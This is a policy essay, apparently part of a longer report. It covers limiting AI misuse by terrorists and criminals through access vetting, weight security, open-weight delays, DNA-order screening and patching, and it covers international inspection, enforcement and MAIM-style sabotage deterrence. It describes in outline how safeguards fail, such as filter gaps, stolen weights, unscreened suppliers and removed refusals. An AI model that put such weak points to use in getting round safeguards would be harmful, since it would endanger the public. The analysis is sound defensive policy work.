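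Governments could estimate how many incidents go unreported by borrowing a method that ecologists use to count fish. Say that companies report ten incidents in a year, and victims independently discover eight, of which four are also on the companies' list. The companies have reported half of the incidents that victims found, so the likely total is

(10 × 8) ÷ 4 = 20

The two lists together contain 14 different incidents, which leaves about six that neither side found. The true number would probably be higher, because both the company and the victim are likely to miss a break-in that leaves few traces.

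## Stopping misuse by groups outside government

A developer that learns from a shared test that its model is dangerous still has to keep the model away from people who would use it to attack. A limit on training doesn't help much, because a small group can run a finished model instead of training its own. Renting the dozen or so chips needed to run one costs about $26,000 a month at $3 per chip per hour, and an inspector looking for large training runs would never notice so few chips.

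Five people who want to cause an epidemic need a capable AI model and biological materials. A criminal gang with one competent programmer also needs a capable model to shut down a city's waterworks, and it has to get past the waterworks' defences.

| Where to stop the group | What can stop it | How this fails | Early sign of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| A model on the developer's computers | Identity checks, filters and closed accounts | Users lie about who they are, or a filter has a gap | Banned users return under new names |
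| The model's weights | Security against theft | A hacker or an employee copies the file | Unexplained data leaves the building |
| Publication of the weights | Tests before release | One developer publishes anyway | Strong models appear online untested |
| Materials | Screening of DNA orders | Orders move to suppliers that don't screen | Inspectors' test orders get through |
| The target | Repaired software and better encryption | Repairs come too late | The list of known flaws keeps growing |

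Several imperfect barriers can together stop most groups. Suppose a group has to get past three independent barriers, each of which stops 90% of groups. Only one group in 1,000 gets past all three, so if 50 groups try, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.999^50, or about 5%. If someone removes one barrier by publishing a dangerous model, one group in 100 gets through, and the chance rises to about 40%. Real barriers are not fully independent, because a patient and skilled group will be better at getting past all of them.

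### Access and theft

Most of the strongest models run only on computers the developer controls, so the developer can filter requests, watch for suspicious patterns and close accounts. It can also reserve the most dangerous skills for customers it has vetted. In September 2026 OpenAI said that its Astra model had reached a "critical" cybersecurity threshold and that only trusted testers would get its strongest hacking abilities at first, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). Since October, Anthropic has let security professionals apply for three levels of access with fewer blocks.

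The waterworks gang would then have to pose as a security company, or take over the account of a real one. Vetting makes this harder, but it also burdens honest people. A security researcher in a poor country who has no well-known employer may fail the same check as the gang. Filters can fail too, and Anthropic discovered a gap that had lasted eleven months. A group that one developer turns away can try another, so governments would need to agree on minimum checks for every developer whose models exceed a capability threshold.

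Someone who steals a model's weights can avoid the developer's safeguards. In February 2023, Meta gave the weights of its LLaMA model only to approved researchers, and about a week later somebody posted them online for anyone to download. A developer can reduce the risk of theft by keeping the weights on few machines, encrypting them, and requiring two employees to approve any copy.

An AI company can also limit how fast data leaves its data center. A two-terabyte model takes about 33 minutes to copy out at one gigabyte per second, but more than two days at ten megabytes per second, which gives the security team a much better chance of noticing. The limit can't be too low, because the model's answers to customers have to leave by the same cables.

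These measures should stop most criminals. They would probably not stop a major government, and a group could then get the stolen model from that government. The United States and China both want to keep frontier models from terrorists, but each may also hope to steal the other's, so neither will describe its defences in detail. They could still agree on a minimum standard of security and promise to warn each other when someone steals a dangerous model. The warning would embarrass the developer, and if a theft became public only when copies appeared for sale, the promise would have failed.

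### Open-weight models

Nobody has to steal an open-weight model, because its weights are public. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, Britain's AI Security Institute explains that developers who publish a model's weights permanently lose the ability to detect misuse, improve the safeguards as people find weaknesses, choose who uses the model or withdraw it. When the institute tested two recent Chinese open-weight models on hacking tasks, the models' safeguards barely interfered.

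How much this matters depends on how good the published models are. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) reports that on 3 December 2026 the best one, Kimi K3.1 Pro from China, had a general ability score that a closed model had reached 93 days earlier. The best American one, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind. Earlier that year, Epoch AI had found an average gap of four months.

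The gap seems to be wider in hacking. The AI Security Institute put it at four to seven months in mid-2026, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. Barry's later *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* used a newer Chinese model, GLM-5.3. The two estimates use different tests, so they don't show whether the gap has widened again since the summer.

The gap gives defenders a short time to prepare. They may have slightly longer than the figures suggest because, as Raschka notes, developers may reach a given score with private models before they release anything. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model with a large jump in hacking ability, in April 2026. A gap of six or seven months would put an open-weight equivalent in October or November. The AI Security Institute cautions that its results do not predict whether open-weight models will repeat that jump.

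There are good reasons to publish most models' weights. Outsiders can study the model directly, and some safety research is impossible without the weights. People can also adapt a model to needs that no large company serves. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) describes a New Zealand broadcaster building speech models for the Māori language and East African farmers diagnosing diseased cassava leaves on a phone with no signal. A hospital that runs its own copy keeps its patients' data in the building and won't lose the model if a foreign company raises its price.

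Openness can also help defenders. Hugging Face used an open-weight Chinese model to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke in, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, argues that a system that stops one attack can stop millions more. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI, a nonprofit that assesses AI risks, calls this overstated, because a hospital can't change its tactics as quickly as a ransomware gang, which can do so in a week.

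Only some of these arguments count against an international limit on the most dangerous models. The cassava model is small enough to run on a phone, so the limit wouldn't affect it. Scrutiny is valuable, but publishing weights provides less of it than people may assume. Mozilla examined 16 notable open releases, and none included the training data information that the standard definition of open source requires. Vetted researchers could also study a dangerous model without everyone else getting a copy.

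The hardest objection to answer is that if nobody may publish models above a certain level, a few companies in two countries will control the best ones, and every other government will depend on them. That concentration is itself a danger to large populations. Delaying publication would do less harm than banning it permanently. Testers could examine a model with its refusals removed, and if it crossed an agreed threshold, the developer would hold back the weights until defences were adequate. Developers could also leave dangerous biology papers out of the training data, which is harder to undo than a trained refusal, although an attacker could still give the model the papers to read.

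Even a delay needs nearly universal support, because once one company publishes a model, groups anywhere can download it. That support doesn't exist. According to Mozilla, Washington debated a ban on open weights in the summer of 2026 and decided against it. The White House's voluntary framework for reviewing the hacking ability of frontier models reportedly leaves out open models, and China urges other countries to promote them. Governments should therefore assume that within a year anyone will have the hacking abilities of today's closed models, and should strengthen the later barriers.

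### Screening orders for synthetic DNA

The five people still have to turn a model's instructions into a living virus. Tests have not settled how much AI helps novices with laboratory work, but AI can't supply the materials. Laboratories usually order synthetic DNA from companies that build it to a requested sequence, so these companies can spot a dangerous order before anyone has made the virus.

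The supplier first checks that the customer exists and has a plausible reason to buy DNA. Software then compares the order with a list of sequences of concern, which are stretches of DNA linked to dangerous germs or toxins. Most orders match nothing and go into production. If an order does match, a specialist considers the sequence together with the customer's work, since a vaccine laboratory may need part of a dangerous virus. If the specialist still has doubts, the supplier refuses the order and reports it to the authorities.

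Screening of synthetic DNA orders began as a voluntary practice. American companies had screening software in the mid-2000s, and the government's first guidance, issued in 2010, was also voluntary, according to *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026). On 5 November 2026 the White House issued a policy with penalties, described in NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees*. Anyone who receives federal money for life sciences will have to buy synthetic DNA only from certified suppliers, which must check customers, screen orders with approved software and report flagged orders. A federal agency will test the suppliers and their software. Violators can lose their funding and be barred from federal grants for up to five years. The policy takes full effect in October 2027.

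The policy also covers benchtop synthesizers, machines that let a laboratory make its own DNA without ordering it from a supplier. These machines will have to block any job that approved screening software has not authorised.

But the rules don't apply to privately funded buyers. *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs* cites an estimate that a quarter of American research on human pathogens has no federal funding. Two bills in Congress could close this gap. In June 2026 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI and leaders of American DNA manufacturers called for mandatory screening in FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping*. The manufacturers also have a commercial reason, because companies that screen bear a cost that competitors can avoid by not screening.

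Coverage elsewhere is patchy. The European Union, Britain and New Zealand have made screening central to their biosecurity policies, according to Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues (2026) in *Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening*, but they don't always legally require it. Britain's 2024 guidance was voluntary, and the European Commission proposed a binding rule only in December 2025. The International Organization for Standardization published a standard for synthetic genes in 2024 that includes screening, and an industry consortium has its own protocol, but both are voluntary.

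Zakaria and colleagues found that only a small fraction of more than 700 known suppliers worldwide have screening that outsiders can identify. Some of the others may screen without publicising it. Many operate in poorer countries whose governments have not yet considered the subject, and such governments are easier to persuade than ones that oppose screening.

Uneven rules can shift the danger to suppliers that don't check, because buyers with bad intentions will look for them. *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad et al., 2026) therefore aims, by 2030, for more than 80% of suppliers to screen both orders and customers, and for policies that keep bad actors from easily telling which suppliers might let an order through. It also aims for 90% of suppliers to recognise sequences of concern in realistic tests. With 80% coverage and 90% accuracy, a dangerous order would have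 a 72% chance of being caught if the buyer couldn't tell the suppliers apart, and close to no chance if the buyer could.

*Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Mehta and Hopkins, 2026) suggests that access to the American market could spread screening without a treaty. A foreign supplier that wants to sell to American universities will have to meet American rules, and may find it simplest to screen all its customers. Other large markets would need similar rules to reach suppliers with no American customers.

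Lists of known dangerous sequences may also miss one that an AI model has redesigned, so NTI wants the government to test screening software against AI-designed sequences. Inspectors could share any failures confidentially with suppliers in every country, including rival countries, since nobody gains when a competitor's software misses a dangerous sequence.

### Project Glasswing and the shortage of repairs

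The gang attacking the waterworks doesn't need to order anything, so once it has a model, only the target's own defences can stop it. In April 2026 Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos Preview could surpass all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws, and decided not to release the model to the public, to give defenders a head start. In one test the model linked several flaws in Linux, which runs most of the world's servers, to turn an ordinary user's access into complete control of a machine.

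Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes how the company gave the model to 11 partners, including Microsoft, Google and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. They would use it to find and fix flaws before other people had similar models. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in free use.

The programme has found flaws much faster than people have fixed them. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reports an analysis of Anthropic's public ledger by Patrick Garrity of the security company VulnCheck. In early November the ledger listed 217 flaws as fixed and another 4,866 as reported to the software's maintainers, so only about 4% of these flaws had been fixed. According to VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026),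 the ledger had gained 15 fixes since September. At that pace, clearing the backlog would take more than 50 years.

Human review is the bottleneck. By October Anthropic had found more than 29,000 possible flaws but had manually reviewed only about 6,000. Maintainers, who are often volunteers, then have to check the reports again. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used data-transfer tool curl, examined 34 of the 45 reports he received and concluded that 19 described no vulnerability.

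The ledger makes the programme look worse than it is, though, because it covers only open-source software. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) points out that this leaves out what companies such as Microsoft and Cisco fix in their own products. In an update on the programme, Anthropic reported that one release from the security company Palo Alto Networks contained more than five times as many patches as usual. Large companies with paid engineers seem to be keeping up much better than volunteers. Many of the flaws in the backlog are also unlikely to lead to disaster, since VulnCheck knew of only two cases in which attackers had exploited any of the 442 published flaws credited to Anthropic.

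Restricting a model protects a waterworks only if someone fixes the software and the waterworks installs the fix before similar models spread. In August 2026, more than 100 companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, warned that organisations had only months to prepare for AI-enabled attacks, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026). Governments could help most by paying the people who maintain the software and sending engineers to small utilities that have none.

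Restricted access is also an awkward basis for an international guarantee. All 11 launch partners are American, and Anthropic presented the model's abilities as a reason for the United States and its allies to keep a decisive lead. A Chinese hospital benefits when someone fixes a flaw in Linux, but China cannot look for flaws in its own software with a model it isn't allowed to use. Giving Chinese defenders access would probably also give it to Chinese intelligence. Rivals could more easily agree to share fixes promptly and to keep lists of unfixed flaws secret.

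### Withholding discoveries about cryptography

A weakness in a widely used encryption method affects everyone who relies on it, unlike a flaw in a single company's program, which that company can repair. In a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) disclosed that each company's researchers, while testing unreleased models, had discovered flaws in some of the cryptographic methods on which internet security depends. The flaws lie in the mathematics of these methods, and the companies said that the public faces no immediate danger from them.

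The companies reported the findings to the US government, restricted access to the findings, and decided not to publish their methods or exactly when they made the discoveries. They are also adding safeguards to keep their models from helping anyone develop new attacks. The solution is to switch to post-quantum cryptography, which consists of newer methods that use different mathematics and resist quantum computers. The two companies plan to finish switching their own systems in the first half of 2027, several years earlier than previously planned.

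Anthropic had chosen differently in July, when *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) detailed new attacks on two encryption algorithms. Those attacks did not affect any system in use, so publication helped other researchers without putting anyone at risk. The December findings concern methods that people still depend on, so secrecy is much easier to justify.

Keeping these weaknesses secret means that a bank in Brazil, for example, has to decide whether to pay for an urgent change without seeing the evidence. Foreign governments may also suspect that American agencies will use the weaknesses before everyone has switched. Secrecy works only until somebody else makes the same discovery. The companies note that American laboratories are not the only ones, and they cite the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's view that slowing legitimate research will not stop adversaries. An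 international procedure could let a few trusted cryptographers from several countries confirm such a finding and recommend a deadline for replacing the method, without publishing the attack. The group would have to be very small, because each member would be another person who knows the secret.

### Whether Resolution 1540 could cover AI

Most of these measures depend on national laws, and the UN Security Council has once before ordered every country to pass laws of this kind. It adopted Resolution 1540 in April 2004, less than three months after the Pakistani scientist A. Q. Khan confessed to selling nuclear technology abroad. The resolution bars states from helping private groups get nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, and requires states to make it a crime for such groups to make, acquire or use them. States must also control related materials through secure storage, record-keeping,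 border checks and export rules. The resolution goes further than the Biological Weapons Convention because it binds countries that never joined the convention and specifies the kinds of controls they need.

The resolution already covers the five people who want to cause an epidemic, so their actions should be a crime in every country, whether or not they use an AI model. It is less clear whether the resolution covers the model itself. Its definition of "related materials" includes technology that could be used to design biological weapons, but only if a treaty or similar arrangement covers that technology or a state has put it on a national control list. One government could therefore bring a biological design model under the resolution by listing it, while another could leave the same model off its list. The resolution doesn't mention DNA screening, though a government could reasonably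 treat it as one of the required controls.

The resolution does not cover a gang that hacks a waterworks' pumps, because the attack involves no nuclear, chemical or biological weapon. Reinterpreting the text would not change that, so the Council would need a new resolution requiring states to secure the weights of dangerous models, make developers vet users of the most dangerous abilities, and punish AI-enabled attacks on essential services.

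Such a resolution would be politically easier to pass than a limit on training, since no government wants terrorists to have these tools. But the United States, which rejects global control of AI, could veto it, and China would probably block any clause that restricted open-weight models. Other countries could fairly object, as some did in 2004, to the 15 members of the Security Council writing laws for all 193 UN members, especially if the rules protected the leading companies from competition.

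Enforcement has been weak as well. A committee of Council members collects reports on Resolution 1540 and arranges help for states that ask, but it has no inspectors. Nearly every country has sent at least one report, but a report can't show that anyone enforces the laws it describes.

DNA screening is the most promising place to start. The United States and China would lose no advantage in AI by adopting it, the United States already requires it for federally funded research, and an inspector can check compliance by placing a test order. The Council could require screening in a short resolution limited to biology, leaving model weights for later. Many governments would then need help more than pressure. Free screening software already exists, but a country with one small DNA supplier may have no official who knows what to do when that supplier reports a suspicious order.

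## Running inspections and responding to violations

Resolution 1540 has no inspectors, but a limit on AI training would need an international body whose staff can enter sites and verify compliance. States would also have to decide in advance what happens when inspectors find a breach.

### The nuclear and chemical inspectorates

Two existing inspectorates are the obvious models. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries don't divert nuclear material from power stations and laboratories to weapons. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) enforces the Chemical Weapons Convention.

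| | IAEA (nuclear) | OPCW (chemical) |
|---|---|---|
| Staff and budget | About 2,500 staff, with fewer than 300 inspectors; roughly €160 million a year for safeguards | About 500 staff, with about 100 inspectors; roughly €85 million a year in all |
| Entry to declared sites | Regular visits, cameras and seals | Regular visits to weapons stores and chemical plants |
| Entry to other sites | At a day's notice if the country has accepted an extra protocol; otherwise by special inspection | Anywhere, if another member demands a "challenge inspection" |
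| Voting | A board of 35, usually by simple majority | A council of 41, by two thirds on matters of substance |
| Secrets | Staff may not disclose them, and a state can reject individual inspectors | The same, and a state may cover equipment unrelated to chemical weapons |

Any member of the Chemical Weapons Convention can demand a challenge inspection of another member. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) then carries it out unless three quarters of its executive council vote within 12 hours to stop it. But no member has demanded one since the convention took effect in 1997. The accuser might have to reveal its intelligence, would be embarrassed if inspectors found nothing, and could expect a demand in return. An AI inspectorate should therefore make some visits at random, including to undeclared buildings, so that a visit doesn't imply an accusation.

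The OPCW's rule on covering equipment would suit data centres well, because inspectors could count chips and trace cables while the operator kept its screens covered.

### What earlier treaties suggest

*How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?*, by Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, analyzes a database from the Alva Myrdal Centre at Uppsala University that covers 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 treaties from 1959 to 2015. In treaties between two countries, the parties inspected each other 95% of the time. Treaties with many members used an institution's inspectors 47.4% of the time, about ten times the rate for two-country treaties. Institutions relied on remote monitoring, such as cameras and seals, eight to nine times as often as states that inspected each other.

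All ten promises not to interfere with another country's satellites and similar monitoring were in treaties between two countries, as were all seven bans on concealment. Andersson Sundén and colleagues think a treaty with many members should include a promise not to interfere, which would be new.

These figures show what negotiators chose, not whether it worked. They also don't show which model suits AI, because even an agreement with a hundred members would depend mainly on the United States and China. Those two countries might insist on inspecting each other and have an institution inspect the other members. Andersson Sundén and colleagues prefer a new institution for all members, partly because its findings would be harder to dismiss as political.

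Staffing the inspectorate would be difficult. IAEA and OPCW inspectors earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at frontier AI companies may earn $500,000 to $3 million. The OPCW also loses experienced people because it limits their employment to seven years. Paying 200 engineers $500,000 each would cost $100 million a year, which is more than the OPCW's whole budget but only about a fifth of the price of 16,000 chips. Many tasks, such as counting chips and checking seals, don't need such highly paid engineers. The inspectorate would also need a rule against inspectors moving straight to a company they had inspected.

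Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, compared 24 of the IAEA's tools with possible equivalents for AI. Krawec asked how technically complex each would be, whether it needed several countries, who would want it, and how soon it could start. Three examples received quite different ratings:

- **High feasibility:** a database of public information. The IAEA's version collects news, scientific papers and social media posts twice a day, and analysts check the entries for the countries they follow. Independent researchers could build one for AI without anyone's permission.
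- **Medium feasibility:** voluntary reports. AI companies could publish more about the computing power they use, their incidents and their outside audits, but they could also stop.
- **Low feasibility:** a complete list of the hardware in each data centre, sent confidentially to an inspectorate. This requires an inspectorate with the power to demand it.

The easiest tool is the least likely to reveal what a government is hiding, and inspectors would need the hardware list to notice missing chips. The database is still worth building now, because the IAEA gets much of its confidence from comparing states' declarations with inspectors' measurements and information published by others.

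### Defining success

The IAEA aims to detect the diversion of a "significant quantity" of nuclear material, roughly enough for one bomb, in time for others to act. A significant quantity is 8 kilograms of plutonium, or highly enriched uranium containing 25 kilograms of uranium-235, the isotope that sustains the explosion. The traditional deadline for detection is one month for material nearly ready for a weapon and a year for material that needs much more processing.

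The equivalent for AI could be enough computing power to train one forbidden model. A run of 10^26 operations takes roughly six months on 16,000 chips or three months on 32,000. Inspectors could therefore aim to notice within a month if 16,000 chips went missing.

Accounting for chips would be easier in one respect than accounting for nuclear material, because chips are whole objects with serial numbers. A plant that separates eight tonnes of plutonium a year and measures it to within 1% can lose track of 80 kilograms, enough for ten bombs. But a bomb will still need about the same amount of uranium in ten years, while more efficient training could mean that after only one year the inspectorate had to detect the loss of as few as 2,700 chips instead of 16,000.

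The definition doesn't work for a finished model. The significant quantity would be a single copy, and the deadline would be hours.

### Following a suspected breach

Suppose South's trade records suggest that North has 16,000 chips it never declared. Under the draft treaty on the website for If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies, North would have 36 hours to acknowledge South's question and five days to answer it. Nuclear inspectors can wait much longer for answers. They have been asking Iran since 2019 about traces of uranium at undeclared sites.

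If the answer is unconvincing, South can request an inspection. Under the draft treaty, a majority of a 15-member council would have to approve it, and North would then have 24 hours to open the site. Officials could watch the building in the meantime and search vehicles leaving it. Under the OPCW's rule, an inspection proceeds unless the council stops it. This would be safer because a divided council couldn't block an inspection.

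A state could still refuse an inspection. In 1993, North Korea refused the IAEA's request for a special inspection of two waste sites and announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. It tested a nuclear bomb in 2006. To prevent a repeat, the draft treaty requires a year's notice of withdrawal, during which the departing state must give up or disable its large groups of chips. A state that is leaving in order to use those chips would probably ignore the requirement, but doing so would at least make its intentions clear.

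Inspectors should report the facts, and a council of states should decide whether there was a breach, so that the same people don't investigate and punish. The agreement should also treat a refusal to admit inspectors as a breach. Otherwise, a state could avoid being found in breach by keeping inspectors out.

The council then refers the case to a body that can impose penalties, usually the UN Security Council. Andersson Sundén and colleagues warn that states don't demand challenge inspections when the violator has a powerful protector, and suggest that unusual computing activity should trigger them automatically. No state would then have to make an accusation, but penalties would be no easier to impose.

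### Syria and the veto

Inspectors backed by a credible threat achieved a great deal in Syria. In August 2013, rockets filled with sarin killed hundreds of people in Ghouta, near Damascus. Under threat of American strikes, Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention within weeks and declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemical weapons. An international mission had shipped them out of the country by June 2014.

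But Syria had not declared everything. A joint team from the UN and the OPCW concluded that government forces had attacked with chlorine in 2014 and 2015. Russia and China vetoed sanctions in February 2017. In October the team also blamed government forces for the sarin that had killed more than 80 people in Khan Shaykhun that April. Russia then vetoed the renewal of the team's mandate, and the team closed.

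No OPCW member has a veto, so in 2018 a vote of 82 to 24 was enough to let the organisation identify those responsible for chemical attacks in Syria. In 2021 its members suspended Syria's voting rights. The United States, Britain and France also bombed several Syrian sites in 2018. None of this made the Syrian government give up its remaining chemical weapons. Inspectors got real cooperation only after rebels overthrew the government in December 2024, and the OPCW then said there might be more than 100 undeclared sites.

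Investigators found the violation, but referring it to the Security Council failed. This problem would be worse for an AI agreement, because the United States and China could each veto penalties against itself. Members therefore need penalties they can apply without the Security Council.

### Iran, sanctions and force

On 12 June 2025, the IAEA's board found in *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025) that Iran had broken its obligations through "many failures" to cooperate since 2019. The vote was 19 to 3, with 11 abstentions, according to AFP's *UN nuclear watchdog slams Iran's 'non-compliance'* (2025). The board found that the agency could not verify that no material had gone to weapons, but it did not find that Iran was building a bomb. It left open when to report its findings to the Security Council.

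Israel attacked Iran the next day, and the United States joined in. *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026) reports that the strikes destroyed or badly damaged the three enrichment plants known to be operating, but that Iran hasn't said what happened to its highly enriched uranium. The IAEA had estimated that the most enriched part of that stock was about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60% uranium-235. It would contain about 264 kilograms of uranium-235, which is more than ten significant quantities.

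In September 2025, Britain, France and Germany restored UN sanctions on Iran through a clause in the 2015 nuclear deal. Once a party complained, the sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted, so no country could veto their return. Russia and China refused to recognise the result, which weakened the sanctions, but the clause is still the best model for an AI agreement.

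The pressure hasn't brought inspectors back. After the board passed another resolution in November 2025, Iran cancelled an agreement on resuming inspections at the bombed sites (Davenport, 2025, *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran*). Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections* reports that a second war began on 28 February 2026 and hit nuclear sites again. In June the board voted 21 to 3 for the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), which called verification of the uranium "long overdue". A year after the finding, the board still had not decided when to report to the Security Council.

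By November 2026, inspectors had still not visited an enrichment plant at Isfahan that Iran declared in 2025, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). The National's *IAEA expresses concern over Iranian underground uranium-enrichment plant* (2026) reports that they didn't know exactly where it was. Western governments accused Iran of "stonewalling". Iran's ambassador, Reza Najafi, replied that blaming Iran for the loss of monitoring reversed cause and effect, according to Press TV's *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026). Both sides have a point, since Iran had obstructed the agency for years, but inspectors were still visiting its enrichment plants until the bombing.

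Military force set back Iran's ability to enrich uranium but left the location of its uranium unknown. An attack on a data centre could have a worse result, because the owner may already have copied the AI model elsewhere.

### No time left to act

Suppose North's forbidden training run takes six months. South detects it after three months, and an inspection takes another month to arrange and complete. If governments then need two months to decide on a response, they will decide on the day the model is finished.

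| Step | Slow version | Fast version | What the fast version needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | 3 months | 6 weeks | More sensors, visits and analysts |
| Inspection | 1 month | 1 week | Teams on call, with visas already issued |
| Decision | 2 months | 1 week | A response that governments agree on in advance |

The decision is the cheapest step to shorten because doing so needs no new equipment. Cutting it to a week would give South about seven weeks to act, even if detection and inspection stayed slow.

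Responding faster helps more than it seems to, because detection is a matter of chance. Suppose South checks once a month and has a 30% chance of noticing the run each time. If inspection and decision together take three months, only the first two checks come early enough, so the chance of catching North in time is 1 − 0.7², or 51%. If they take two weeks, five checks come early enough and the chance rises to 1 − 0.7⁵, or 83%. Raising the chance of detection per check to 50% while keeping the slow response would give only 75%. To be deterred, North must expect a penalty about as large as its gain if the chance of being caught is 51%, but only a fifth as large if it is 83%.

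North could respond by using 32,000 chips to finish in three months. South would have no chance of acting in time with the slow response, but with the fast one, two checks would still come early enough for it to act. The extra chips would also be harder to hide.

A quick decision is politically difficult because governments like to keep their options open and the evidence may be wrong. They could split the decision into two steps. If North refused an inspection or failed to explain what inspectors found, it would have to switch off the suspected chips within a day. The council could then take longer to decide on heavier penalties. If North turned out to be innocent, a common fund would compensate it. At $3 per chip per hour, idling 16,000 chips costs about $8 million a week, which is little compared with the danger. The system would be failing if governments began to extend the one-day deadline.

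### Choosing a penalty

Possible responses to a violation range from taking away the violator's vote to a missile strike. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) recommends responses severe enough to leave the violator materially worse off but proportionate enough to avoid spiralling escalation.

| Response | What it can do | How it fails | Early sign of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspending benefits | Deny votes, technical help or shared models | The violator doesn't need them | It stops attending meetings |
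| Cutting off chips | Slow later projects | The violator makes or smuggles its own | Its data centres keep growing |
| Economic sanctions | Make cheating expensive | Other countries keep trading | Trade moves through neighbours |
| Sabotage | Delay a training run | Engineers repair the damage | The run restarts within days |
| Military attack | Destroy chips and buildings | Copies survive, or a war begins | The violator scatters its chips |

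Suspending benefits works only if members value them. The IAEA gives members in good standing access to nuclear technology and training, and Krawec suggests looking for an AI equivalent. Medical AI models and computing time would attract many countries, though probably not the United States or China.

Cutting off a violator's chip supply is a serious long-term penalty, but it wouldn't stop a run already under way. If a chip fails about once in 50,000 hours, a violator that repaired nothing would still have about 84% of its chips after a year. This penalty works better against countries that buy chips than against China, which makes its own.

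Sanctions between the two leading powers, the United States and China, would hurt both. In 2025 China restricted exports of rare earths, which American factories need, and the two countries agreed on a trade truce that autumn. Each can therefore do real harm to the other, but each would be tempted to settle before the violator had given anything up.

The draft treaty allows military action as a last resort. Members could sabotage, seize or destroy AI hardware, even in countries that never joined, and the target is not supposed to retaliate. But a treaty can't bind countries that have not accepted it, and a nuclear-armed government is unlikely to treat a missile strike as routine enforcement.

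### Mutual assured AI malfunction

Rivals might also threaten sabotage without any treaty. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, call this mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War. They argue that a country with superintelligence could dominate everyone else if it had sole control, or destroy them if it lost control. In their view, rivals would disable the project before either could happen, and since each government knows this, none would dare to make a bid for dominance.

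The sabotage would escalate in stages, giving the target several chances to back down. A rival might first secretly corrupt a training run, then openly attack the data centre's computers, and only later fire missiles at the centre. The main trigger would be an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research without human involvement.

Critics doubt that anyone could recognise when a response should be triggered. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, note that a nuclear launch is unmistakable, while AI improves in small steps, none of which seems worth a war. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) adds that spies could mistake a new cloud service for a race to superintelligence, or miss a breakthrough that needed few chips.

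Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that deterrence can work without a precise line. American generals have never specified which cyberattack would bring a nuclear response, yet nobody has shut down the American power grid. Hendrycks and Khoja also expect a recursion to take months or years to produce superintelligence, which would leave time to act. The comparison with the grid is weak because everyone would notice a blackout, while a recursion would happen inside a company. Even METR's evaluators, working inside Anthropic, could only roughly estimate how much the company's AI progress had sped up, and a foreign intelligence service would know much less.

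A second objection is that sabotage may only delay a project. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) notes that Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's enrichment plant, probably affected only 11% of the centrifuges it could have reached. Developers also save copies of a model during training and can resume from one of them. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the threat of sabotage is useful even if it doesn't stop a determined rival, because protecting a project costs money and slows it down. This is reasonable, but a delay is a weak deterrent for a government that expects to dominate the world afterwards.

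The most serious objection is that MAIM could start a war. *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025) warned of a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror". Under the 2018 US nuclear policy, which Wildeford and Delaney cite, a sufficiently damaging cyberattack might bring a nuclear response. It is also unclear whether AI companies and scientists would be legal targets in a war, according to *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025).

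*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) puts the contrast with nuclear weapons into a formula. A nuclear first strike is worthwhile only if the prize V satisfies

V > (I + (1 − π) × D) ÷ π

where π is the chance that the strike disarms the enemy, D is the damage from retaliation if it doesn't, and I is the cost of striking. Let I be 1 and D be 100. If π is 90%, a prize of about 12 is enough. If the enemy has missiles on submarines and π falls to 10%, the prize has to exceed 910, so both sides wait. In an AI race, the paper argues, the loser has no second strike, so fear of retaliation doesn't hold the leader back. This depends on the assumption that the winner gains absolute dominance. Wildeford and Delaney think that nuclear forces could probably survive, which would keep retaliation possible.

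Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM relies on stopping a project early, not on retaliating afterwards, and that the danger of war comes from the race itself. They argue that states would be tempted to attack each other's projects even without MAIM, and that agreed stages, better communication and inspections would make this less chaotic. They compare MAIM to American action against Iran's nuclear programme. That comparison looks less persuasive than it did in September 2025, because Iran's uranium is still missing and there has been a second war.

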